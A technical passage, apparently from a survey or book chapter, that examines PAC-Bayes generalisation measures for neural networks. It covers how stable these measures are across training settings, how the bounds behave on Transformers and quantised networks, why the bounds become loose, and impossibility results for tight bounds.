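Normalisation layers can make a network scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying all its trainable weights by a positive constant leaves its function unchanged. Building on work by Li and Arora, Zhang and Louis prove that two training runs of such a network can produce the same function at every step while the weights in one grow exponentially relative to those in the other.

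The case without momentum is short. If $L(cw) = L(w)$ for the training loss $L$, differentiating gives $\nabla L(cw) = \nabla L(w)/c$, so larger weights have smaller gradients. An ordinary run with learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$ follows

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\lambda\eta)\,w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t).$$

Now define inflated weights $\tilde w_t = c^t w_t$, with $c$ slightly above 1. Multiplying the equation by $c^{t+1}$ and using the gradient rule gives

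$$\tilde w_{t+1} = c(1-\lambda\eta)\,\tilde w_t - c^{2t+1}\eta\,\nabla L(\tilde w_t).$$

This is still gradient descent, with a learning rate that grows by a factor of $c^2$ per step and less shrinkage from weight decay. At $c = 1/(1-\lambda\eta)$ the weight decay disappears. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, the norm of the inflated weights would be about 148 times as large after 100,000 steps, and the learning rate about 22,000 times as high. The two networks would still make identical predictions. The full theorem covers SGD with momentum.

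Zhang and Louis increased the growth factor in an MNIST experiment, using a fully connected network with normalisation after each hidden layer and a frozen output layer. Test error stayed near 10%, but the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude.

$D$ has to rise, because $w_0$ stays fixed while the weights grow. The rise in $\mu_{\text{orig}}$ is more surprising, because $\sigma$ should grow in proportion to the weights. Zhang and Louis don't explain why it didn't. The frozen output layer is one possible cause. Its weights keep their original size, so if the search adds noise there as well, $\sigma$ can't exceed what that layer tolerates, however large the hidden-layer weights become. The search may also have reached the top of its interval. Either problem would lie in how $\sigma$ was measured, and would not count against dividing the norm by the tolerated noise. Reporting $\sigma$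 separately would help to identify the cause.

### An instability score

To compare measures on one scale, Zhang and Louis take networks with the same architecture and dataset and find all pairs whose test errors differ by at most one percentage point. If a measure has values $C_r$ and $C_s$ for such a pair, its conditional measure spread (CMS) is

$$\text{CMS} = \operatorname{median}\,|\log C_r - \log C_s|.$$

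The measure typically differs by a factor of $e^{\text{CMS}}$ between two equally accurate networks. A second score, the excess CMS, is the median for pairs trained with different settings minus the median for pairs that differ only in random seed.

The experiment used seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight seeds, which makes 224 networks for each combination of three architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Network-in-Network) and two datasets (FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10). The table gives medians over the six combinations. The scores for the four $\mu$ measures apply to $\sqrt{\mu/m}$.

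| Measure | CMS | Typical factor | Excess CMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 1.405 | 4.1 | 1.612 |
| $\lVert w\rVert$ | 0.895 | 2.4 | 1.102 |
| $\mu_{\text{init}}$ | 0.965 | 2.6 | 1.066 |
| $\mu_{\text{orig}}$ | 0.516 | 1.7 | 0.638 |
| $1/\sigma$ | 0.419 | 1.5 | 0.503 |
| $1/\sigma'$ | 0.238 | 1.3 | 0.284 |
| $\mu_{\text{mag-init}}$ | 0.103 | 1.11 | 0.114 |
| $\mu_{\text{mag-orig}}$ | 0.084 | 1.09 | 0.088 |
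| Parameter count | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two equally accurate networks typically differ by a factor of four in $D$. The excess scores are high, so the training settings cause most of this variation and random seeds cause little of it. $\mu_{\text{init}}$ is less stable than $\mu_{\text{orig}}$ in all six combinations.

The architecture also matters. The measure $\mu_{\text{init}}$ typically varies by a factor of 1.5 for Network-in-Network on CIFAR-10, which is closest to the networks in the earlier ranking studies, and by a factor of 3.4 for DenseNet-121 on FashionMNIST. The earlier studies therefore tested this measure in unusually favourable conditions.

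The magnitude-aware measures look far more stable, but much of this stability comes from their formula, in which $\sigma'$ appears mainly inside a logarithm. If $\sigma'$ rises from 0.1 to 0.127, $1/\sigma'$ falls by 21%, but the square root of $\log(1+1/\sigma'^2)$ falls by only about 5%. Any measure that hardly responds to the trained weights looks stable, and the parameter count, which doesn't depend on them, looks perfectly stable. Zhang and Louis acknowledge this and treat stability as necessary but not sufficient. A more informative score would divide the spread among equally accurate networks by the spread among networks with different errors.

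### The marginal-likelihood bound

As a comparison, Zhang and Louis use a PAC-Bayes bound by Valle-Pérez and Louis that works with functions instead of weights. Its prior $P$ gives each function the probability that a network with random weights computes it. Let $C(S)$ be the set of functions that classify all $m$ training examples correctly. The posterior $Q$ is the prior restricted to that set, so $Q(h) = P(h)/P(C(S))$ for every function $h$ in it. The ratio $Q(h)/P(h)$ is the same for all these functions, and the KL divergence is therefore

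$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \log\frac{1}{P(C(S))}.$$

$P(C(S))$ is the marginal likelihood, the probability that random weights fit the whole training set by chance. For two classes, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over training sets and $1-\gamma$ over functions $h$ drawn from $Q$, the error $L(h)$ on new data satisfies

$$-\log\big(1-L(h)\big) < \frac{\log\frac{1}{P(C(S))} + \log m + \log\frac1\delta + \log\frac1\gamma}{m-1}.$$

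This bound depends on the data by construction. The probabilities of all $2^m$ possible labellings add up to 1, so a random labelling has an average probability of $2^{-m}$. Its KL is at least $m\log 2$ on average, which puts the bound at about 0.5 or higher, as it should be when there is nothing to learn. In the pixel experiment, the bound rose from 0.142 to 0.532 for the fully connected network and from 0.101 to 0.504 for ResNet-50. On two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, it also ordered the datasets correctly and followed the slopes of their learning curves.

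The value of 0.142 corresponds to about 1,530 nats for 10,000 examples, or 0.15 nats per example. The test error was about 3%, so the bound is loose by a factor of four but far from vacuous.

The bound is stable, but it does not take the trained weights into account. Zhang and Louis estimate $P(C(S))$ with a Gaussian process, which describes an infinitely wide network with random weights. Networks that differ only in learning rate, batch size, optimiser or weight decay therefore get the same value, so the bound cannot rank them. These are four of the seven settings in the 2019 study.

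### Objections and replies

Optimisers affect which function a network learns and how well it generalises, so some researchers would defend a measure's sensitivity to the optimiser. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should respond when the function changes in a way that matters, but they object to large changes in a measure while test error and predictions stay essentially fixed. They recommend comparing optimisers either at matched points, such as the first epoch with 100% training accuracy, or with the inflating schedule.

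This reply is strongest for the inflating schedule, where the predictions are provably identical. The instability score matches only test error, and two networks that each misclassify 8% of images may misclassify different ones. A valid bound can also be looser for one network than for the other. But a measure meant to explain the generalisation gap should give similar values when the gaps are similar.

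Another objection is that better measures already exist, including normalised sharpness and distance from initialisation, which reduces the effect of width. Zhang and Louis answer that they tested refined measures of this kind and still found reversals. Their evidence is convincing for $D$, which is among the least stable measures in the table. However, their instability tables omit the worst-case relative noise measure $1/\alpha'^2$, which ranked networks best in 2019.

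Critics of the marginal-likelihood bound point out that it describes an idealised wide network, ignores data augmentation and can't represent feature learning, the process by which a finite network adapts its hidden units to the task. The bound may be steady only because it leaves out things that matter. Zhang and Louis accept these limits and describe the bound as a calibration tool. If a measure of the trained weights still tracked test error in some setting where the bound stopped doing so, they would count that as evidence for the measure.

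### Transformers trained to translate

Yang and colleagues studied language instead of images, training 360 Transformers to translate German into English. They varied the number of training sentences from 160,000 to 2.56 million, used eight learning rates, and changed either the width or the depth. They tested 28 measures, including $\mu_{\text{init}}$, $\mu_{\text{orig}}$, $1/\sigma^2$, the magnitude-aware versions of these three, and two distances from initialisation, one of them $D^2$.

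They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, and defined the generalisation gap as training BLEU minus test BLEU. For each of the 360 settings, they calculated how well each measure's ranking of the training epochs matched the rankings by gap and by test BLEU.

Most measures based on weight size, including the PAC-Bayes ones, correlated with the generalisation gap in the expected direction. None of the PAC-Bayes or margin measures predicted test BLEU satisfactorily, and measures that track the gap often ranked models in reverse order of quality.

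These results are compatible because the Transformers never came close to fitting their training data. Suppose that between an early checkpoint and the end of training, a model's training BLEU rises from 20 to 38 and its test BLEU rises from 19 to 30. The gap grows from 1 to 8, but the translations are much better. The weights have also moved further from initialisation, so $D$ rises with both the gap and translation quality.

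The correlation with the gap is weak support for the theory, because $D$ and the gap both tend to grow during training, and the epoch number would probably correlate with the gap about as well. Yang and colleagues also compared models that differ in a single setting, which is more informative. The weight-based measures again correlated better with the gap than with test BLEU when learning rate or width varied. When the number of sentences varied, they had to be divided by $m$ or $\sqrt m$ to correlate well with the gap.

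In the image studies, higher values of the measures often went with worse networks, so reversing their sign would not make them good predictors of quality. Yang and colleagues had more success predicting BLEU from the distribution of eigenvalues in each weight matrix. They also tested 51 pretrained language models, but only with measures that need no data, which excludes every measure based on tolerated noise.

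### Quantised networks and a vision transformer

AskariHemmat and colleagues trained 243 Network-in-Network models at each of four precisions on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 1,944 in all, and measured the gap as test loss minus training loss. The average gap fell from 0.302 at full precision to 0.224 at two bits on CIFAR-10, and from 1.48 to 0.86 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 gap narrowed because training loss rose by 0.119 while test loss rose by only 0.041. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.1% to 86.1%, so here, as with the translation models, a smaller gap did not mean a better network.

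They computed the PAC-Bayes measures for eleven combinations of network and dataset, each at four precisions, but reported no correlation coefficients. Their published values allow 33 comparisons between a quantised network and its full-precision version. The magnitude-aware measure $\mu_{\text{mag-init}}$ was lower for the quantised network in 31 of them, and $\mu_{\text{orig}}$ in 13. If quantisation always narrows the generalisation gap, $\mu_{\text{mag-init}}$ gets the direction of the change right in almost every comparison, and $\mu_{\text{orig}}$ in fewer than half.

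That assumption depends on how one defines the gap. One of the eleven networks was DeiT-T, a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet:

| Precision | Gap in loss | Gap in error (points) | $\sqrt{\mu_{\text{orig}}/m}$ | $\sqrt{\mu_{\text{mag-init}}/m}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.10 | 2.4 | 8.1 | 19.7 |
| 8 bits | 0.99 | 0.8 | 27.4 | 18.2 |
| 4 bits | 0.99 | 2.4 | 34.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 bits | 0.98 | 4.4 | 171.2 | 19.9 |

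All three quantised versions have smaller generalisation gaps than the full-precision one when the gap is measured in loss, and $\mu_{\text{orig}}$ orders each of these three pairs incorrectly. The two-bit version has the largest gap when the gap is measured in error, which is what the PAC-Bayes theorem bounds. For these error gaps, $\mu_{\text{orig}}$ orders five of the six pairs correctly and $\mu_{\text{mag-init}}$ orders four. Four networks are too few to show that either measure works on vision transformers, but the result weakens the case for preferring the magnitude-aware one.

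The ImageNet results for ResNet-18 are harder to interpret. At full precision, it classified 71.5% of test images and 70.0% of training images correctly, so the gap between test and training error was negative. Yet its test loss was 2.23 and its training loss 1.18. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the two losses were computed under different conditions. The ImageNet ResNets also started from pretrained weights, and AskariHemmat and colleagues do not say whether they measured $D$ from those weights or from a random initialisation.

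### Recent work on transformers and fine-tuning

Some recent work on transformers uses PAC-Bayes theory without testing these measures. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a PAC-Bayes bound whose prior is the distribution of the initial weights. The posterior is centred on a flat solution constructed in the proof, so the bound does not require measuring how far a trained transformer has moved from its initialisation.

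*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* includes a magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes measure and a sharpness measure weighted by the distance moved in training. It studies test data drawn from a different distribution than the training data, a case the PAC-Bayes theorem above does not cover.

Fine-tuning would be a natural test for distance from initialisation, because $w_0$ is then the pretrained model, which already contains most of what the network needs. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. But *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the link between sharpness and generalisation "has barely been discussed" for LoRA.

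### What carries over

In all six combinations of architecture and dataset in the instability test, $D$ and $\mu_{\text{init}}$ vary widely with training settings, even between equally accurate networks. $\mu_{\text{orig}}$ is steadier in all six, and it also ranked networks better than $\mu_{\text{init}}$ on CIFAR-10, on SVHN and on a transformer-like architecture. The main point in favour of distance from initialisation is that it grows when labels are wrong. This holds for both fully connected networks and ResNet-50, though the strength of this effect depends on the optimiser.

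Other results depend on the setting. The measures level off after interpolation under SGD with momentum but keep rising under Adam. When scrambling destroys the signal, $\mu_{\text{orig}}$ rises in fully connected networks but falls in ResNet-50. A smaller generalisation gap implies a lower test error only among networks that fit their training data about equally well. The 2019 study ensured this by design, but it was not true of the translation models or the quantised networks.

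## Where the bound becomes loose

The worked example with $D = 20$, $\sigma = 0.02$ and 50,000 training examples gave a KL of 500,000 nats and a square-root term of 2.24. If the noisy copies misclassify 10% of the training images, the bound on their error is 2.34. Several steps in the derivation contribute to this figure. A guarantee for the trained network without noise is far looser. From here on, we assume the example network has a million weights.

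### A few sensitive weights set the noise for all

If we add small, independent noise with standard deviation $s_i$ to each weight $i$, the training loss rises by about $\tfrac12\sum_i h_i s_i^2$, where $h_i$ is the curvature of the loss in that weight. Suppose that 1% of the weights have 10,000 times the curvature of the rest. If every weight has the same noise standard deviation $\sigma$, the 10,000 high-curvature weights cause 99% of the rise in loss. They alone limit $\sigma$ to 0.02, although the other 990,000 weights could tolerate much more noise.

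With two noise levels, standard deviations of 0.014 in the sensitive weights and 0.14 in the others cause the same total rise in loss. If all weights moved equally far and the prior has the same width for all of them, the general Gaussian formula gives a KL of about 27,900 nats instead of 500,000, and the square-root term falls from 2.24 to 0.53.

The prior doesn't need to identify the sensitive weights in advance. Each one adds about 2.3 nats to the KL divergence because its noise is ten times narrower than the prior, for a total of 23,000 nats. The total is this small only because few weights are sensitive. If half of them were, it would be 1.15 million nats, and equal noise on every weight would give a smaller bound.

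Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, object to equal noise for the same reason and choose the noise that minimises an upper limit on the KL. In real networks, the sensitive directions usually mix many weights. Fully describing the noise for a million weights would take about 500 billion numbers, so any practical calculation has to approximate it. The curvature formula may also fail at a noise level of 0.14, so the saving could be smaller than in this example.

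### More data lowers the bound slowly

When the KL is large, the square-root term is close to

$$\frac{D}{2\sigma\sqrt m}.$$

It falls with more data only if $D/\sigma$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt m$. The measured growth rates of $D$ leave little room:

| Growth of $D$ | Square-root term if $\sigma$ stays constant | Effect of ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| $m^{0.25}$ | $m^{-0.25}$ | falls by 44% |
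| $m^{0.35}$ | $m^{-0.15}$ | falls by 29% |
| $m^{0.4}$ | $m^{-0.1}$ | falls by 21% |
| $m^{0.5}$ | constant | no change |

In the MNIST experiments where $D$ grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$, training on ten times as much data reduced test error by 63%. If $D$ grew as $m^{0.4}$ in the running example, a tenfold increase to 500,000 examples would reduce the term only from 2.24 to 1.78. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 30 trillion times the original amount of data, compared with 500 times if $D$ stayed fixed.

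These figures assume that $\sigma$ doesn't change. If a network that fits more images tolerates less noise, the bound improves even more slowly. Even a decline in $\sigma$ as slow as $m^{-0.1}$ would stop the improvement.

Nagarajan and Kolter considered replacing $w_0$ as the prior's centre with the centre of the smallest ball that contains every network SGD would produce from the same initialisation on different training sets. This does not remove the problem, because the distance between networks trained on separate samples grows about as fast as $D$, so the ball grows too.

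### Removing the noise

The bound so far covers noisy copies. To cover the trained network, one has to show that the noise hardly changes its outputs. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, did this with margins. They require that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every output score by less than $\gamma/4$ on every possible input. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

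$$L(w) \le \hat L_\gamma(w) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(6m/\delta)}{m-1}},$$

where $\hat L_\gamma(w)$ is the share of training examples on which the margin is at most $\gamma$.

If the noise changes each score by less than $\gamma/4$, it changes the difference between two scores by less than $\gamma/2$. So whenever the trained network misclassifies a new input, its noisy copy has a margin below $\gamma/2$ on that input. Similarly, the trained network has a margin below $\gamma$ on any training example where a noisy copy has a margin below $\gamma/2$. A PAC-Bayes bound on how often the noisy copies have margins below $\gamma/2$ therefore links the trained network's error on new inputs to how often its margin is below $\gamma$ on the training examples.

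With the same KL, the constant raises the square-root term in the running example from 2.24 to 12.6. A factor of 4 comes from the loose version of the PAC-Bayes theorem that Neyshabur and colleagues start from, and a factor of $\sqrt2$ comes from discarding the noise draws that change the outputs too much, which can double the KL.

The larger loss is in $\sigma$. The noise now has to be harmless on every possible input, and the proof has to establish this from the weights alone. It uses the spectral norm of each layer, $\|W_i\|_2$, which is the largest factor by which the layer's weight matrix can lengthen a vector. Suppose the noise adds a matrix $U_i$ to layer $i$ of a ReLU network with $d$ layers. The layer's input has length at most $B\prod_{j<i}\|W_j\|_2$ without noise, where $B$ is the greatest length of an input to the network. The noise turns this into an error of at most $\|U_i\|_2$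 times that length, and each later layer can enlarge the error by its own norm. Let $r_i = \|U_i\|_2/\|W_i\|_2$ be the relative size of the noise in layer $i$. If no $r_i$ exceeds $1/d$, the errors from all layers add up to at most

$$e\,B\,\|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2\cdots\|W_d\|_2\,(r_1+r_2+\dots+r_d).$$

The factor $e$ appears because noise can also make each layer amplify errors slightly more, by up to $1+1/d$, and $(1+1/d)^d$ is always below $e$. With at most $h$ units per layer and a spectral norm of $\beta$ in each, keeping the total below $\gamma/4$ leads to

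$$\sigma = \frac{\gamma}{42\,d\,B\,\beta^{d-1}\sqrt{h\log(4hd)}}.$$

In the running example, let each layer have 1,000 units and a spectral norm of 2, and let the margin be 10 on inputs of length 10. Depth then has this effect, with $D$ still at 20:

| Layers | Noise the proof allows | Square-root term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00006 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 0.000003 | 85,000 |
| 10 | 0.000000045 | 5.6 million |
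| 20 | 0.00000000002 | 12 billion |

The ten-layer network tolerates noise of 0.02 on its training images, but the proof covers only noise 440,000 times smaller. The product of norms is accurate only if every layer stretches the signal as much as it can. This requires the most-stretched directions of successive layers to line up, and in trained networks they mostly don't. Exponential growth is only part of the problem. If every layer had a spectral norm of 1, the product would be 1 at any depth, but the term for ten layers would still be about 11,000.

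The product of spectral norms can also make a bound grow with more data. In Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST networks, this product grew in proportion to the number of training examples, $m$. As a result, two bounds that use distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$, or almost fivefold for ten times the data, though they behaved better with larger batches. A bound based only on the parameter count would have fallen as $1/\sqrt m$.

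Džiugaitė (2019), in *Studying generalization in deep learning via PAC-Bayes*, explains that removing the noise requires a posterior tightly concentrated around the trained weights, while a small KL requires the prior to put enough probability there too. Meeting both requirements is hard without knowing the data or the distribution they come from. Džiugaitė attributes the large KL in almost all applications to a poor choice of prior.

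### Using noise tolerance on the training data

A network's tolerance to noise in its weights is easy to measure on the training images, but a guarantee for the trained network also needs tolerance on new images. Taking this for granted would assume part of what the guarantee is meant to prove. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, apply PAC-Bayes to the conditions that make a network tolerant, and so prove that tolerance on the training images carries over to new ones.

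The proof requires three kinds of condition to hold on every training example. Each hidden layer's output vector must not be too long, small changes in one layer must not grow too much before reaching a later one, and no unit's input may be too close to zero. It works up through the network one layer at a time. If the conditions hold for the lower layers on some input, noise hardly affects the next layer's quantities on that input. The proof can then use PAC-Bayes to show that the next layer's conditions also hold on most new inputs. At the output layer, the same argument applies to the margin and hence to the error.

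The resulting complexity term is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{D^2}{\sigma_*^2\,m}},$$

where $\sigma_*$ is the noise level that the conditions guarantee to be harmless. The factor $d$ appears because each layer adds conditions that have to carry over. No product of spectral norms appears, because the proof uses how the layers interact on actual inputs instead of assuming that each one stretches the signal to its limit.

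In MNIST networks with 40 units per layer, most of the quantities that determine $1/\sigma_*$ lay between 1 and 100 and grew with depth $d$ as $1.57^d$. The corresponding product of norms grew as $2.15^d$. Both rates are exponential over this range, but at ten layers the first gives a factor of about 91 and the second about 2,100.

The condition on the units' inputs is unrealistic. It keeps the noise from switching any ReLU unit on or off, which makes the effect of the noise easy to follow through the network. But the bound depends on the single input closest to zero, over all units and training examples. A network with ten layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50,000 images, has 500 million such inputs. If their typical size is 1 and they are spread smoothly around zero, the closest will be within a few billionths of zero.

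Nagarajan and Kolter's bound was orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones at moderate depths, and was smaller only in very deep, narrow networks, such as one with 28 layers of 40 units. They also repeated the calculation while ignoring, for each image, the half of the units whose inputs were closest to zero. The quantity that had made the bound so large then fell to around 100. This version is not a valid bound, but it suggests that a proof that allowed a few units to switch on or off would give a much tighter one.

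### Fewer directions that matter

Yi and colleagues keep the requirement that noise be harmless on all inputs, but they reduce the penalty for width. A network with $K$ classes has only $K$ output scores. To a first approximation, noise in the $h^2$ weights of a layer can therefore change the outputs on a given input only through $K$ directions. Their framework describes sensitivity with a matrix $A$, chosen so that noise $u$ changes no output by more than $\|Au\|$. The noise that minimises their limit on the KL has covariance

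$$\sigma^2\left(I + \frac{16\kappa\|w\|_2^2}{\gamma^2}A^\top A\right)^{-1},$$

with $\kappa \approx 4.05$. It is small where $A$ is large and keeps its full size $\sigma$ where $A$ is zero.

With only $K$ sensitive directions per layer, the factor $h\log(dh)$ under the square root of the 2017 bound becomes $K$. For ten layers of 1,000 units and ten classes, that factor falls from about 9,200 to 10. If the constants are similar, the term would shrink about 30-fold, from 5.6 million to roughly 185,000.

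The proof uses only a first-order approximation of the change in the outputs, so it isn't complete for noise of finite size. It also uses one set of $K$ directions per layer, although these directions differ from input to input. The bound still contains the product of spectral norms, and it uses the weights' distance from zero. If one accepts the approximations, the framework removes most of the dependence on width but leaves the dependence on depth.

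### The square root is wasteful at low error

The theorem has a tighter form, from which the square root follows as a simplification. Let $a$ be the average training error of the noisy copies and $b$ their average error on new data. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{kl}(a\|b) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(2m/\delta)}{m-1}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(a\|b) = a\log\frac ab+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

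The small kl is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $a$ and $b$. The square-root form follows from a standard inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)\ge 2(b-a)^2$. This inequality is nearly exact when $a$ is around one half but very loose when $a$ is near zero, because an average of rare events varies much less than an average of fair coin flips.

To use the tighter form, one searches numerically for the largest $b$ that satisfies it. With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the bounds on $b$ are:

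| KL (nats) | $a=0$, square root | $a=0$, kl form | $a=0.1$, square root | $a=0.1$, kl form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.072 | 0.010 | 0.172 | 0.149 |
| 5,000 | 0.224 | 0.095 | 0.324 | 0.283 |
| 27,900 | 0.528 | 0.428 | 0.628 | 0.604 |
| 500,000 | 2.24 | 0.99995 | 2.34 | 0.99999 |

At a KL of 500 nats, the kl form is seven times tighter than the square-root form if the noisy copies make no training errors, but only 14% tighter if their training error is 10%. Choosing $\sigma$ by the usual threshold therefore loses most of the advantage. With error-free noisy copies, the kl form can certify an error of at most 10% if the KL is under about 5,250 nats, compared with 985 for the square-root form. This raises the limit on $D/\sigma$ from about 44 to about 102.

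The kl form also tightens faster as the training set grows. With no training errors, the bound is roughly $D^2/(2\sigma^2m)$ when it is small. If $D$ grows as $m^{0.4}$ and $\sigma$ is constant, ten times the data lowers the bound by 37%, compared with 21% for the square-root form.

In the last row, the kl form gives a value below 1, as it always does when $a$ is below 1, but 0.99995 is no more useful than 2.24. The kl form also does not change how the measures rank networks that have the same training error under noise, because $b$ then rises with the KL.

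### A classifier that generalises although its bound cannot be small

More careful derivations could reduce all of these losses. Nagarajan and Kolter asked whether some would remain even in the best possible derivation. They studied uniform convergence, the technique behind most generalisation bounds, which limits the difference between training error and error on new data for every classifier in a set at once. They used the smallest set that could work, which contains only the classifiers the learning algorithm produces from typical training sets.

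Their main example is a linear classifier with two classes, $y = \pm1$. Each input has a few coordinates that contain the signal, $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$, and $n$ coordinates of Gaussian noise with a total squared length of about 32, where $n$ is much larger than $m$. The weights start at zero and take one gradient step on the training set, so they become the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

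On a new input, the signal contributes $4y$ to the output. The noise coordinates contribute a random amount with a standard deviation of $32\sqrt{m/n}$, which is about 1 if there are 1,000 noise coordinates per training example, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, the noise coordinates also line up with their own copy stored in the weights, which adds $32y$ and brings the output to about $36y$.

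Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input, while keeping the labels, changes the output to about $4y - 32y = -28y$, so the classifier misclassifies every example in this mirrored set. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the mirrored set is exactly as probable as the original. Any collection of typical training sets that covers at least three quarters of the probability must contain some set together with its mirror image. A uniform bound therefore has to allow for a difference of almost 1 between training and test error, although the classifier's real generalisation gap is close to zero.

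Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew to 65,536 points. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them. The effect depends on the task, because with an outer radius of 2 the network made no errors on the moved points.

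### Does this apply to PAC-Bayes?

This result applies to the usual PAC-Bayes bounds for a network without noise. The kl form limits the difference between training error and true error in both directions, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that this remains true after two common ways of removing the noise. In the linear example, a margin-based bound like that of Neyshabur and colleagues must be close to 1. A bound that adds the change in error caused by the noise must be at least about 0.22, which is not vacuous but does not shrink with the true error.

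The theorem does not cover bounds on the noisy copies themselves, but for the linear example the formulas above give one. The distance moved is $D = 6\sqrt m$, which grows just fast enough that more data stops helping. The classifier tolerates noise of $\sigma \approx 5$ on its training set, so the square-root term is about 0.6 for every $m$ and the bound is 0.7. It tolerates much less noise on new data, where its outputs before noise is added are 4, compared with 36 on the training data. The noisy copies therefore have an error of about 44% on new data, which makes the PAC-Bayes bound only moderately loose for them, whereas the trained classifier is almost perfect.

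Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks similarly learn a simple rule plus many tiny fluctuations around the training points, which rarely affect predictions on new inputs. Adding noise or compressing the network might remove these fluctuations, which would explain why tight bounds exist for modified networks. The theorem also does not cover strictly one-sided bounds or training with explicit regularisation, of which Nagarajan gives weight decay as an example.

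### A threshold on a line

Another limit concerns the KL itself and appears even in the very simple task of learning a threshold on a line, where points to the left are negative and points to the right are positive. A few dozen examples are enough to learn a good threshold, because any value that separates the two classes in the sample will probably do well.

Suppose the data are just two neighbouring points on a grid of $N$ gaps, one on each side of the true threshold. A posterior with low error has to put most of its probability in the gap between them. Any prior gives at least one of the $N$ gaps a probability of at most $1/N$. If the true threshold is in that gap, the KL divergence between posterior and prior is at least roughly $\log N$, which grows without limit as the grid gets finer.

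Livni and Moran (2020), in *A limitation of the PAC-Bayes framework*, prove more generally that for any algorithm that learns such thresholds, some data distribution makes the PAC-Bayes bound arbitrarily large. The result depends on the thresholds having unlimited precision. If they are 32-bit numbers, a uniform prior over them keeps the KL below about 22 nats, which adds little to the bound with 50,000 examples. The theorem therefore rules out a PAC-Bayes proof that covers every distribution on the real line, but not a tight bound for a particular network stored in a computer.

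### Bounds that cannot be tight for every dataset

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) ask in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* whether any bound can be close to the true error for all algorithms and all data distributions. They assume an overparameterised setting, which they define as one where no algorithm can learn every distribution under consideration from $m$ examples.

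Suppose a network can fit every binary labelling of 100,000 images, and it is trained on 50,000 of them until it fits them perfectly. If its predictions for the other images are all correct, its error over the full set is zero. If the true labels of those images are random, it gets about half of them wrong, and its error over the full set is about 25%. The training set and the trained network can be identical in both cases, so a bound that depends only on them has the same value in both and must differ from the true error by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

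Their theorem makes this precise for sample sizes up to half the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class of networks can label in every possible way. At these sample sizes, any such estimate of the error is off by about 1/8 or more in roughly half of the cases they consider. Gastpar and colleagues argue that PAC-Bayes measures based on flatness are estimates of this kind, but acknowledge that other researchers may disagree.

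Knowing the training algorithm only partly helps in judging how well a network generalises. If an algorithm returns the same network whatever the data, that network's training error is an unbiased estimate of its error on new data. But an algorithm that learns well has to favour some rules over others. When the training data fit both a favoured rule and a less favoured one, the algorithm returns the favoured rule, and neither the data nor the algorithm shows whether that rule is right.

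Gastpar and colleagues work this out for simple arithmetic rules. With 11 possible labels, a wrong rule has an error of about 91% and the right one has none. For any algorithm biased towards a suitable subset of these rules, every estimate is off by at least 45 percentage points in at least 40% of cases. Some network architectures can provably learn similar rules, called parities, with SGD, so the example is less artificial than it looks.

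The two impossibility results make different assumptions. Nagarajan and Kolter fix one data distribution and show that a particular proof technique fails on it, even when the proof can use full knowledge of the distribution. Gastpar and colleagues allow any technique, but they require it to work for many distributions at once. Their result therefore doesn't show that a bound must be loose for CIFAR-10. One can also still estimate the error on a separate validation set, because this uses data outside the training set.

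Gastpar and colleagues accept that one might not aim for a bound that is tight for all distributions, and might instead check whether it is tight in the case at hand. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised networks state which distributions it is meant for, or what it assumes about the algorithm. The prior in a PAC-Bayes bound partly specifies this. With a Gaussian prior centred at $w_0$, the bound can be small only if some noise-tolerant network close to $w_0$ fits the data well. Otherwise the bound will be large, whether or not the trained network generalises.

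## What has made tight bounds possible

When the prior and posterior have equal noise, the size of the bound depends mainly on the KL per training example,

$$\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2 m}.$$

In the running example, with $D = 20$, $\sigma = 0.02$ and 50,000 examples, the KL divergence is 10 nats per example. A bound of about 10% needs roughly 0.1 nats per example, even if the noisy copies of the network make no training errors. Researchers have closed this gap by changing the noise, the point from which they measure distance, or the complexity measure itself.

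| Remedy | Reference point | What replaces $D^2/(2\sigma^2)$ | Examples that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised noise | $w_0$ | a KL with a learned noise level for each weight | all |
| Trained prior | weights trained on part of the data | squared distance from those weights, over the noise | the remaining part |
| Pretrained prior | weights trained on another dataset | squared distance from those weights, over the noise | all |
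| Compression | any weights fixed in advance | the length of a compressed description | all |

### A noise level for each weight

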